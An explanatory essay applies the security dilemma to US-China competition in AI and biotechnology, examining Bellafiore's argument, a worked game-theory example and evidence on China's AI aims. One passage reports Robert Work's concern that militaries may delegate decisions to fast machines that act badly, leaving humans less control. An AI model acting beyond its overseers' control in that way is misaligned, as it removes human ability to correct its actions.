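# Competing with China in AI and biotechnology without becoming more like it

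## What is a security dilemma?

A security dilemma arises when steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. The idea is about 75 years old and originally concerned armies and navies. Scholars of international relations use it to explain how countries that would all prefer peace can end up arming against one another, and sometimes fighting. It also underlies a current argument by many American officials, executives and writers that the United States must adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, the engineering of living things for practical ends, as fast as possible because China will. Robert Bellafiore's 2025 essay in The New Atlantis extends the dilemma to the harm a country can do to its own people while keeping up with a rival.

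### Herz and Butterfield

The German scholar John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), with the atomic bomb much in mind. Herz describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them, a condition scholars call anarchy. Each group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it. To escape the others' power, it gathers more of its own, which makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst." This can happen even if no group is greedy. Herz thought the cycle was as old as human society and the nuclear standoff was only its most extreme form.

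The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at nearly the same idea at the same time, in *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* and the book *History and Human Relations*. He objected to telling every war as a story of good men fighting bad ones. Later historians, with more distance, often find two frightened states, each sure of its own peaceful intentions and unable to convince the other of them.

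Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether states can escape the dilemma. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders overcoming their mutual suspicion. Herz believed that adversaries could come to understand each other's fear. A government that agrees with Butterfield has little reason to try to reassure its adversaries.

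### How the spiral works

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) developed the idea into a theory. Jervis observes that householders can bar their windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States can rarely protect themselves this way, because much of what makes them safer also threatens their neighbours.

The naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War illustrates each step of a security dilemma. No government can be sure what another intends, and even a sincere promise does not bind future leaders. So a state arms for defence, as Britain did when it sought a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. The rival takes alarm, because a fleet that could do this could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies, whatever Britain intended. The rival then responds, as Germany did by building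 a powerful navy of its own. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis judges that Grey was right to see the German navy as an instrument against Britain, but that the British overlooked how exposed the Germans already were to them.

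Two failures of empathy sustain a security dilemma. A government does not notice that its own arms frighten others, and it assumes that others know those arms are defensive. It therefore treats any objection as an admission of guilt. In 1949, US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty threatened only aggressors. He said that any nation that complained should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues, which meant that a Soviet protest could only count as evidence against the Soviets.

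Jervis uses two simple games to describe the choices states face. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, every hunter does best if all hold their posts and trap the stag. The next best outcome is catching a rabbit while the others stay put, followed by everyone chasing rabbits. The worst is staying at one's post while someone else runs off. For states, the matching order is mutual disarmament, being the only one armed, an arms competition, and being the only one disarmed. All the hunters most want the stag, but they may still fail to catch it because a hunter who doubts the others will chase a rabbit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the top two outcomes swap places, so each player would most like to be the only one armed. If the game is played once, arming is the only rational move. If it goes on indefinitely, cooperation becomes possible again, because each side would give up the option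 of cheating if the other did too.

Jervis gives an example of officials thinking this way, a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better or worse off. The memorandum's author therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. People who claim that the United States must adopt a technology because China will may likewise overlook the possibility that neither country adopts it.

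### Offence, defence and telling them apart

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the weapons of the time. Offence has the advantage when a state can destroy its opponent's army and take its land more easily than it can defend its own.

The severity of a security dilemma depends partly on the cost of defence relative to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs to spend only 50 cents on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If one side spends an extra $100 million, the other responds with $50 million, the first adds $25 million, and the increases shrink towards zero. If it takes two dollars to offset one, the same $100 million leads to a response of $200 million, then $400 million, and the increases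 keep growing. The balance between attack and defence also matters in a crisis. When the attacker has the advantage, waiting is dangerous, so even a state that wants only to survive has a reason to strike first.

The other variable is whether a state can tell offensive weapons and policies from defensive ones. A line of forts cannot occupy territory. Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which made it harder for them to invade Russia and for Russia to invade them. Heavy tanks and large mobile guns, by contrast, are especially useful for breaking through fortifications. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other, get warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons, and identify which weapons to ban by treaty. But the two can be hard to tell apart. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat in the disarmament talks between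 the wars, said that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, even though such missiles seem purely defensive.

Together the two variables give four situations.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reasons to strike first. | A dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be secure at once. |
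| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states get warning of it. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states need no offensive arms, and aggressors give themselves away. |

Europe before 1914 illustrates both the most dangerous and the safest of Jervis's four worlds. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and Europe's leaders expected the next one to be the same. They also saw little difference between preparing to defend and preparing to attack. So they fixed their alliances in advance, reacted sharply to each other's budgets, and felt strong pressure to move first once war looked likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argues that if the generals had understood this, each army would have rushed to its own trenches and frightened no one, and Europe could have been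 in the safest world. Mistaken beliefs about technology made Europe more dangerous, which is a reason for some care with confident claims about what a new technology will do for whoever gets it first.

In Jervis's view, defence has been stronger for most of history, but offensive and defensive arms have looked alike. Fortresses made attack harder, but the field armies and mobile guns that supported them could also invade a neighbour. There is no good historical example of the remaining combination, in which attack is easier than defence but visibly different from it. Jervis imagines two powers that rely on missile-carrying submarines when submarine-hunting has become very effective. The hunting forces would be plainly offensive, and a peaceful state could decline to build them.

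### Frightened states and aggressive ones

All this assumes that both sides would settle for what they have. Some states want more, and the right policy towards them is nearly the opposite. If a government holds back its forces and addresses its rival's grievances, it can reassure a frightened rival but becomes an easier target for a predatory one. A military build-up may deter a predatory state, but it drives a frightened one to arm.

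Awareness of the security dilemma makes a government more likely to mistake an aggressor for a state acting out of fear. The standard example is Britain's treatment of Hitler. Many in Britain had concluded that the First World War was an avoidable mistake, and they were predisposed to see Germany's complaints as limited and legitimate. Jervis writes that their policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe."

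Telling the two apart is hard because both may buy many weapons. When Mussolini claimed in January 1939 that Hitler's arms programme was defensive, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack, and asked what more arms could be for. His inference was sensible, but Jervis warns that states often draw it wrongly because they underestimate how threatening they look to others. Offensive realists, most prominently John Mearsheimer, go further and say that no state can ever be sure of another's intentions. They think states will take an advantage whenever they can get one, and that the dilemma cannot be escaped.

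Some policies make sense whichever kind of rival a country faces. Inspection gives early warning, and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones limits what a cheat can gain before the other side notices. Karl Mueller, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, applies similar reasoning to AI competition. Making data centres and networks more resilient, or getting better at tracing cyberattacks to their source, protects a country without giving it much new power to harm others. Mueller does not expect reassurance to work quickly, because reputations change slowly, foreign governments trust actions over words, and a country "cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure."

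### Is competition in AI an arms race?

Politicians and journalists often call the contest with China an AI arms race. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Pete Hegseth as saying, while Secretary of Defense, that military AI "is going to be a race" and that speed therefore wins. Scholars use the term more narrowly. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, takes its definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace. In an arms race, by this definition, two or more countries with roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Military budgets historically grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 per cent, sometimes by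 20 or 25.

Scharre grants that the United States and China arguably fit the description as rivals, but the spending does not fit it. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US spent $5 billion on defence research and development in AI in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of a budget of more than $700 billion. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the military whose organisation can absorb the technology. Private companies spend far more, but mostly not on weapons. *AI and Arms Races*, a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis, makes the simpler objection that AI is not an arm and that having the most advanced AI does not guarantee a strategic advantage.

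The budget argument is sound as far as it goes, but military AI spending is a small part of the defence budget. On the 2020 figures, it would have to grow about fifteenfold in a year to raise the whole budget by 10 per cent. Two armed forces could react closely to each other's every move in AI long before that. Wallace's condition about domestic causes may be more revealing. In a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026), the historian of war Lawrence Freedman describes how states lock themselves into competitions driven as much by domestic pressures as by any real need abroad.

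Scharre regards "security dilemma" as the more accurate name for the competition, but does not conclude that the competition is harmless. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that acted faster than people, even if the machines acted badly. If the United States automates as well, both sides end up with less control over their own forces and no lasting advantage. Scharre also takes up the political scientist Charles Glaser's caution that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. It becomes a problem when the rival's reaction leaves everyone worse off.

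### Technologies that are neither swords nor shields

AI and biotechnology fit Jervis's categories badly because they are general-purpose, meaning that they serve many industries, as electricity does, and dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military applications. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cite algorithms that manage supply chains and can also coordinate swarms of drones on a battlefield. Much of biotechnology is also dual-use. Laboratory methods for growing a virus and learning how it spreads help vaccine makers, but could also help someone build a weapon.

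A foreign observer can see what a fortress is for, but can tell much less about the purpose of a data centre or a virology laboratory. Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart and the technology is deeply integrated into both sectors. An inspector who looked closely enough to be sure how it was being used would also learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses.

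That puts both technologies mostly in the row of Jervis's table where offensive and defensive arms look alike. Nobody has settled whether they favour attack or defence, which determines their column. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) concludes that how faster military competition in AI affects the danger of war between great powers depends partly on which of the two the new technologies favour. The answer may well differ between uses such as breaking into computer networks and shooting down drones.

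General-purpose technologies also widen the range of things a state may see as a threat. Scharre argues that, over the long run, the larger advantages from AI may come from civilian uses that raise productivity and economic growth. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing output and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 industrialisation had raised Europe's share to 62 per cent and left China with 6 per cent, and Europe's military power had grown as well. A state that fears a similar shift has reason to watch how its rival uses AI in hospitals, schools and offices as closely as it watches the rival's arsenal, and to feel that it must match that use.

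## How could competing with China make a country more like China?

A country that adopts a technology to keep up with a rival also takes on its effects on workers, schools and government. Robert Bellafiore, managing director for policy at a think tank (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025), argues in *Eat Your AI Slop or China Wins* (2025) that the United States is now in this position with China. According to the summary in The New Atlantis, which published the essay, the United States can either win by embracing technologies that "make us more like our enemy", or protect itself from their dehumanising effects and become subject to a totalitarian power.

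### Bellafiore's argument

Bellafiore begins with the English novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in an 1863 letter to an editor that people were becoming subservient to machines and proposed, with some irony, destroying every machine. His later novel *Erewhon* imagines a people who have done so and live in a remote valley. Bellafiore thinks Butler had to put them there because a neighbour with fewer scruples about machines would have conquered them anywhere else. Remote valleys and islands are common settings for imaginary societies, so this is thin evidence of what Butler thought about rivalry. But a country that gives up a powerful technology does depend on its neighbours either doing the same or leaving it alone.

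Bellafiore adapts Jervis's security dilemma and argues that keeping up with a rival harms the adopting country's own people, even if the rival never responds. He calls this the "technological security dilemma". The harms he lists are job loss, social fracture, the loss of skills and traditions, and a state with more power over its citizens.

Written out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The country with the more advanced technology gains the upper hand economically and geopolitically, and eventually militarily.
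2. China will develop AI and biotechnology whatever the United States does.
3. If the United States holds back, it will therefore fall behind and risk losing its independence.
4. Developing these technologies as fast as possible may do serious harm to Americans.
5. No such harm would be as bad as falling behind China.
6. So the United States must develop them as fast as possible, "no matter what damage results."

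Bellafiore presents this conclusion as a trap, and wonders whether a country caught in it can keep both its technological dominance and its humanity for long. The trap depends on the fifth premise, because a government could accept the first four and still decide that some harms at home are too great to accept. The fifth premise also underlies Bellafiore's remark that, by the logic of the dilemma, national security requires accepting domestic harms.

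His historical examples support the first premise better than the fourth. He cites the computers that Britain and the United States built during the Second World War, the race to the Moon, and SEMATECH, a consortium the United States launched in the 1980s to stay competitive with Japan in semiconductors. Rivalry drove all three, but none is an obvious case of a country damaging its own society, and Japan was an American ally. A closer parallel would be a country that kept up with an enemy and became a worse place to live as a result.

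Bellafiore's description of China is also in some tension with the model he borrows, in which both states may simply be frightened. He describes an adversary that lacks concern for its own people or anyone else's and could reduce the United States to a "vassal state". If that description is right, the United States faces something closer to an aggressor than a security dilemma. But falling behind China is less dangerous than the essay assumes if China is mostly frightened.

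### "There is no third option"

Bellafiore quotes several executives and investors who already reason this way. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska write in *The Technological Republic* that America's adversaries will not stop to debate the merits of technologies with critical military uses but "will proceed." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen writes that the greatest risk of AI is that China dominates it and the West does not. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in the Washington Post that either the United States will win with a democratic vision of AI or China will win with an authoritarian one, and that "there is no third option."

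These quotations don't fully support the conclusion. Karp and Zamiska are writing about military and national-security applications. Many of the harms that worry Bellafiore, such as people retreating into virtual worlds or becoming unable to function without ChatGPT, come from other uses. A country would have to accept those harms to defend itself only if it could not have the military uses without the consumer ones. There is some reason to think it couldn't, since the same models can serve both and consumer sales help pay for research, but this may be true of some products and not others.

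Altman offers two options, an American lead or a Chinese lead. He leaves out two others: both countries could have AI of about the same quality, or both could hold back. Either may be hard to achieve. But a country that fails to lead does not necessarily become subject to its rival. The Soviet Union, for example, did not become subject to the United States when it lost the race to the Moon.

Bellafiore says it would be a mistake to dismiss Andreessen and Altman as merely lobbying for government favours. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives reasons to be more suspicious. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War" and linking to a five-point plan. Andreessen made his remark about Chinese dominance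 in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. The writer Robert Wright, a guest on Sinica's *But China!*, thinks "But China!" is the talking point most likely to mislead people.

Bellafiore is right to answer the argument on its merits, because a self-serving argument can still be correct. The speakers' interests matter more when judging the estimates it relies on. The argument depends on comparing the danger from China with the harm at home, and a company that sells AI has a reason to rate the danger high and the harm low. It gains from a policy of speed and bears only a small part of any unemployment or surveillance that follows.

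### Earlier versions of the worry

Americans were arguing about this well before ChatGPT. *Data, Surveillance, and the AI Arms Race*, which the security expert Bruce Schneier published in 2019, opens with what was then the conventional story. In this story, China can collect data on its citizens without restraint and use it to make its AI systems more powerful. Western countries cannot or will not do this, so China will win. Anyone who believes the story has a reason to see privacy as a handicap.

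In July 2019 The Intercept ridiculed the idea that the United States was on the losing side of an "ever-widening Dystopia Gap". One of its examples was Pete Buttigieg, then a Democratic presidential candidate, who had warned in a debate that China would soon be able to far outperform the United States in AI. He said that China's authoritarian model was becoming an alternative to the American one, and called for investment in domestic competitiveness. The Intercept objected that he was urging investment in the very technology he associated with authoritarianism. This is a little unfair to Buttigieg, because a country can invest in AI without buying the kinds that China's police use. But The Intercept also asked what the United States would be trying to beat China at, a good question that the people it quoted had mostly skipped.

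Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, applied the security dilemma to AI seven years before Bellafiore and proposed ways to reduce the danger. The China Story's *Conscious Decoupling* used the phrase "technology security dilemma" in its subtitle to describe the unwinding of economic ties between the United States and China. Bellafiore's claim that people who think about new technologies have given the idea little attention is therefore only partly true. Both earlier works concern relations between rival powers, and Bellafiore's contribution is to include what each country does to itself.

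### Three kinds of harm

Bellafiore's list of harms does not distinguish among general social damage, increased state power over citizens, and resemblance to China, though these can occur separately.

Mass unemployment and dependence on chatbots would harm the United States without making it more like China, and might even make it less so. *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's success alarmed the Chinese government, which feared for its ideological control and its place in the competition. The government responded by regulating generative AI to preserve stability at home. If the United States let chatbots spread with few rules in order to win, it would be less like China in that respect.

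A state can also gain power over its citizens without closely resembling China. Tech Policy Press' *The Tech Arms Race Is Reshaping Our Lives and Threatening Democracy* describes pressure of this kind in Europe, where civilian and military technology are merging. Under European data protection law, privacy is everyone's right. In a newer way of thinking, personal data is a security asset, and the goal is to protect "our citizens' personal data" from hostile foreigners. That could leave European governments freer to use the data themselves. Europe would still have contested elections and independent courts, and it is trying to catch up with the United States as well as China.

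Competition makes a country more like China only if the rivalry leads it to adopt a feature that China has and it previously lacked. Predictive policing would count if American police adopted it to keep up with China, but not if they did so to save money. A country might emulate China, copying its methods because they seem to work. It can also become more like China without copying, because a network of facial recognition cameras gives similar powers to any police force that owns one.

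The resemblance to fear is in how a government treats its people, while some other kinds are harmless. For example, an opinion article in the Daily Caller (2025) argues that Beijing is trying to spread cheap AI as widely as possible while Americans try to build the best AI. It recommends that the United States also put scale ahead of sophistication and embrace open-source technology. This would deliberately copy China, but it is hard to see how it would make any American less free.

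Embryo screening illustrates these differences. Bill Drexel's *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, in The New Atlantis, describes Orchid Health, an American company that offers to sequence the whole genome of embryos created through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The company looks for single-gene disorders and for combinations of genes that may predispose a child to psychiatric conditions or obesity. Another company, Heliospect Genomics, has offered to screen embryos for intelligence. If only rich parents bought such services, inherited advantages could deepen inequality without any government involvement. By contrast, the Chinese Communist Party's 2021 five-year plan made it a national goal to "improve the quality of the birth population." The United States would become more like China if its government adopted such a goal and pressed parents to serve it.

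Different harms also call for different remedies. A law that stopped the police from using facial recognition would not help people who lost their jobs to AI, who might need retraining instead. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, supports using AI in defence except in ways that would make democracies more like autocracies.

Haste may also make a country less safe, so Bellafiore's choice between security and humanity is less clear-cut. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* uses a term from the council's fellow Sebastian Mallaby to describe policymakers' need to encourage innovation to stay ahead of China, prevent a national security catastrophe and reassure an anxious public. In this account, developing AI faster makes a country more secure in one way but may make it less secure in another.

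### A two-state example

Whether a country should keep up with its rival depends on whether the harm at home would outweigh the harm of falling behind. The following example makes the comparison exact. The example and its numbers are invented and do not come from Bellafiore.

Suppose two countries each decide whether to adopt a technology or abstain. Adopting does a country harm *c* at home, which includes all the harms above. A country that adopts alone also gains *g* from leading. A country that abstains alone loses *L* from falling behind. If both adopt, neither leads, and each suffers only *c*. If both abstain, each gets 0. Let *g* be 6 and *L* be 10, and let *c* be the same for both. The table gives one country's result for three values of *c*.

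| | c = 4 | c = 8 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival abstains, country adopts** (6 − c) | 2 | −2 | −6 |
| **Rival abstains, country abstains** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Rival adopts, country adopts** (−c) | −4 | −8 | −12 |
| **Rival adopts, country abstains** | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| **Best choice** | Adopt, whatever the rival does | Do what the rival does | Abstain, whatever the rival does |

When *c* is 4, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by adopting, whether its rival abstains (2 rather than 0) or adopts (−4 rather than −10). So both adopt and get −4, although they would each get 0 if they both abstained. This is Bellafiore's trap, and his conclusion holds in this case.

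When *c* is 8, the countries are in Jervis's Stag Hunt. Neither wants to adopt alone, because it would gain 6 from leading but lose 8 from adopting. But if its rival adopts, a country does better to adopt too and get −8 than to fall behind and get −10. There are two stable outcomes, one in which both adopt and one in which both abstain, and both countries prefer the second. A country does better to abstain as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will adopt is below one half. Each country's beliefs about the other can therefore decide the outcome, and a leader who keeps announcing that the rival is certain to adopt may help bring about the worse one.

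When *c* is 12, the harm at home is greater than the harm of falling behind, so abstaining is best even if the rival adopts. More generally, with *g* at 6 and *L* at 10, a country should always adopt if *c* is below 6, always abstain if *c* is above 10, and do what its rival does if *c* is in between.

All this assumes that the rival also minds the harm. Bellafiore's China does not, so suppose that the harm counts as 0 for the rival but still as 8 for the United States. If the United States abstains, the rival gets 6 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. If the United States adopts, the rival gets 0 by adopting and −10 by abstaining. The rival therefore always adopts. Mutual restraint fails, because the United States then gets −8 by adopting and −10 by abstaining, so it adopts too. This is the strongest version of Bellafiore's case, in which a country that would gladly have abstained has to harm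 itself because its rival does not care about a similar harm.

Even then, the United States does not have to adopt "no matter what damage results." If the harm at home were 12, it would do better to abstain and lose 10, even though the rival would be certain to adopt. With an indifferent rival there is no hope of mutual restraint, but there is still a limit to how much harm keeping up is worth. Bellafiore's conclusion holds only if the harm at home is smaller than the harm of falling behind, and that has to be shown.

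The assumption that the rival's cost is 0 also needs care. The regulations that Zeng describes suggest that the Chinese government thinks some kinds of AI can harm the regime. It may worry a good deal about chatbots that discuss forbidden subjects but very little about people who lose their privacy, and it may even see surveillance as a benefit. So the rival's cost probably varies with how AI is used, and may be below 0 for some uses and well above it for others. Whether the Chinese government is trying to reach the most powerful AI first is a separate question.

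The example also simplifies by treating a country as one person, although adoption often benefits some people and harms others. It also treats adoption as all or nothing. In practice, a government might adopt the uses with a large *g* and a small *c*, such as software that finds flaws in its own computer networks, and reject those that would do the most harm at home.

### How bad would a Chinese lead be?

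Bellafiore writes that in a world run by China's "digital authoritarianism", privacy would disappear, automated policing would make civil liberties obsolete, and a global social credit system would stop disobedient people from getting credit, using their bank accounts or riding the subway. Arthur Herman warns in an article for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that Beijing wants to replace societies founded on liberal principles with a "totalitarian template", which would include a new definition of what it is to be human. According to the Daily Caller article, if the world comes to rely on Chinese AI, Beijing will govern how people, markets and states perceive things and behave.

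These accounts skip some steps. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens does not gain control over people in other countries by doing so. Even if Chinese companies sold most of the world's AI, Beijing could keep an American off the New York subway only if American institutions cooperated or it had enough power to coerce them. It is more plausible that widely used Chinese AI would shape what people read, since those who train a model influence how it answers political questions. That would be a serious loss, but much less serious than becoming a vassal state.

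Dependence on a rival's supplies is a more familiar danger. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, reports that 79 per cent of a group of biopharmaceutical companies relied on firms based in China for at least part of their manufacturing. It expects China to steal technology, expand production until it has cornered the market, and then cut off supplies. China already stopped selling the United States gallium and germanium, two minerals used to make semiconductors, in late 2024. The commission cites an official estimate that a complete ban on exporting the two minerals could lower American GDP by $3.4 billion. That is only about 0.01 per cent of the economy, although a shortage of medicines could do harm that GDP does not measure. A country can also reduce this danger by stockpiling or finding other suppliers, without adopting a technology throughout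 society.

A Chinese lead would be worst if it were permanent. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin identifies a belief behind American strategy that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people, gains a permanent advantage. Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but thinks this belief needs closer examination. If a country that comes second can catch up a year or two later, *L* is a temporary loss. If the leader can use its AI to disarm its rivals, including their nuclear forces, *L* could be enormous. Nobody has observed such a lead, and preventing the second loss would justify much more harm at home than preventing the first.

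*L* should also reflect how likely the disaster is. Suppose that subjection to China would be a loss of 40, on the scale of the earlier example, and that falling behind brings a one in four chance of it. Then *L* is 10. If the chance is one in ten, *L* is 4, and a country facing a harm of 8 should abstain whatever its rival does. But for someone who puts the loss at 1,000, a 2 per cent chance makes *L* 20, which would justify even the harm of 12. People who disagree about how fast to go often disagree about numbers like these, which no one can measure reliably.

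Abstaining might not prevent the harm at home either. If Chinese AI became the cheapest and best available, Americans could lose jobs to it or grow dependent on it, much as they would with American AI. The United States would then suffer part of *c* whether it adopted early or not, and would have less say over how the technology worked. This strengthens the case for keeping up in consumer products. The case is weaker for surveillance, because a government does not have to buy a system just because another country makes a cheap one.

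The fear of falling behind also applies to genetic enhancement. Jamie Metzl, in *The designer baby debate could start a war*, asks readers to imagine leading a country that has opted out of a genetic arms race by banning embryo selection and the alteration of human sperm, eggs and embryos. They would have to wonder what would happen if other countries did not do the same. But any advantage from selecting embryos would take about two decades to appear, because the children would have to grow up first. A country that abstained would have time to see whether the method worked, so falling behind should be less frightening than it is with computer networks or drones.

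A country may well lose least by falling behind in the uses of technology that would make it most like China. A 2019 article in The Intercept noted that analysts were worried about the Chinese city of Tianjin, which planned to spend $16 billion on AI. It quoted a Bloomberg report that it would soon be hard to go anywhere in Tianjin without being watched. The article concluded that if this was what the money bought, second place sounded "more than fine."

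The best reply to this is the story Schneier reported, in which surveillance at home produces data that make AI stronger everywhere else. How true that is depends on the data. Footage of commuters in Tianjin is unlikely to help anyone design a better missile, but genetic data may help improve AI for medicine. Drexel writes that China has a clear advantage in human genomic data, which it has gathered from its Uyghur minority and from millions of women abroad through prenatal tests, while Western privacy laws make large databases hard to build. If AI for medicine does need such data, protecting people's privacy puts a country at a competitive disadvantage, and a government that wanted to keep up would feel some pressure to collect data in a similar way.

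## Is China running the same race in AI?

Bellafiore assumes that China will develop AI whatever the United States does. Many American officials and executives go further and accept a race narrative, the claim that the two countries are in a contest for AI supremacy that one of them will win. In the strongest version of this narrative, the contest is for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission that called in 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. China certainly wants AI and spends heavily on it, but the evidence that its government is racing to AGI is much weaker.

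### China's stated aims

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In August 2025 the State Council launched its current programme, AI Plus, to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. The Korean news site OhmyNews reports in *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* that the programme aims for new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

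AGI hardly features in these plans. Transformer found no reference to it in the AI Plus document and, in the five-year plan of March 2026, only a cautious phrase about exploring "development paths" towards it. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool for many industries more than a machine that outdoes people.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee the same thing in April 2026. Chan (2026) says in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and that Chinese developers are mostly running several other races. The developers compete to make models cheap to run, for instance by activating only part of a model for each piece of text. They compete for users by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download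 and run. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. They also compete to build AI into physical products. The robot maker Unitree said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund.

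Spending fits this description. When Chan testified, Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese spending has since grown quickly. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is raising its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, according to OhmyNews. But the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize the country's compute (the processing power used to train and run AI), a step Transformer calls necessary for a serious state effort to build AGI.

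China's current AI priorities are partly a matter of necessity. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than American ones, partly because of American export controls, and much less capital. If China is staying out of the race because it lacks chips, it might join once it has enough, so its current priorities are only a moderately good guide to its future ones.

China's plans are also a poor guide to what it has achieved. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng told World Geostrategic Insights that AI Plus is a slogan for mobilising people and "not a clear strategy". Officials said at a press conference in December 2026 that just over 30 per cent of large industrial firms used AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. Baidu, which sells AI, has claimed that 81 per cent of Chinese companies use agents in their core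 work. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys comparing adoption in the two countries contradict each other, and says it is doubtful that China has a clear advantage.

If China is not trying to reach AGI first, one argument for speed is weaker, because Americans have less reason to fear a sudden and permanent defeat. But China is plainly trying to spread AI as widely as it can. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI in use throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. This supports another argument for speed, which is Bellafiore's assumption that China will adopt the technology whatever the United States does. The loss from falling behind, called *L* in the earlier example, does change, because a country that loses ground in factory robots or cheap software does so over years and usually has time to notice and respond.

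### The gap in late 2026

A US lead in AI could mean a lead in models, chips, electricity or use of the technology. Dan Wang, a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, compared the first three in The Freedom Frequency in November 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used scores on standard tests, called benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

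| What the figure compares | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Models from leading American and Chinese labs | US ahead by 6 to 9 months | Wang |
| The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the best closed models on public sale | Kimi behind by about 3 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight and closed models at cybersecurity tasks | Open-weight models behind by 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
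| Total compute | US has roughly 7 times as much | Wang |
| Electricity generating capacity added since 2020 | China nearly 2,000 gigawatts, US roughly 200 | Wang |

A lag of three months means, roughly, that the Chinese model now scores as well as the best American models did three months ago. The same lag may mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly and a small one when they are improving slowly.

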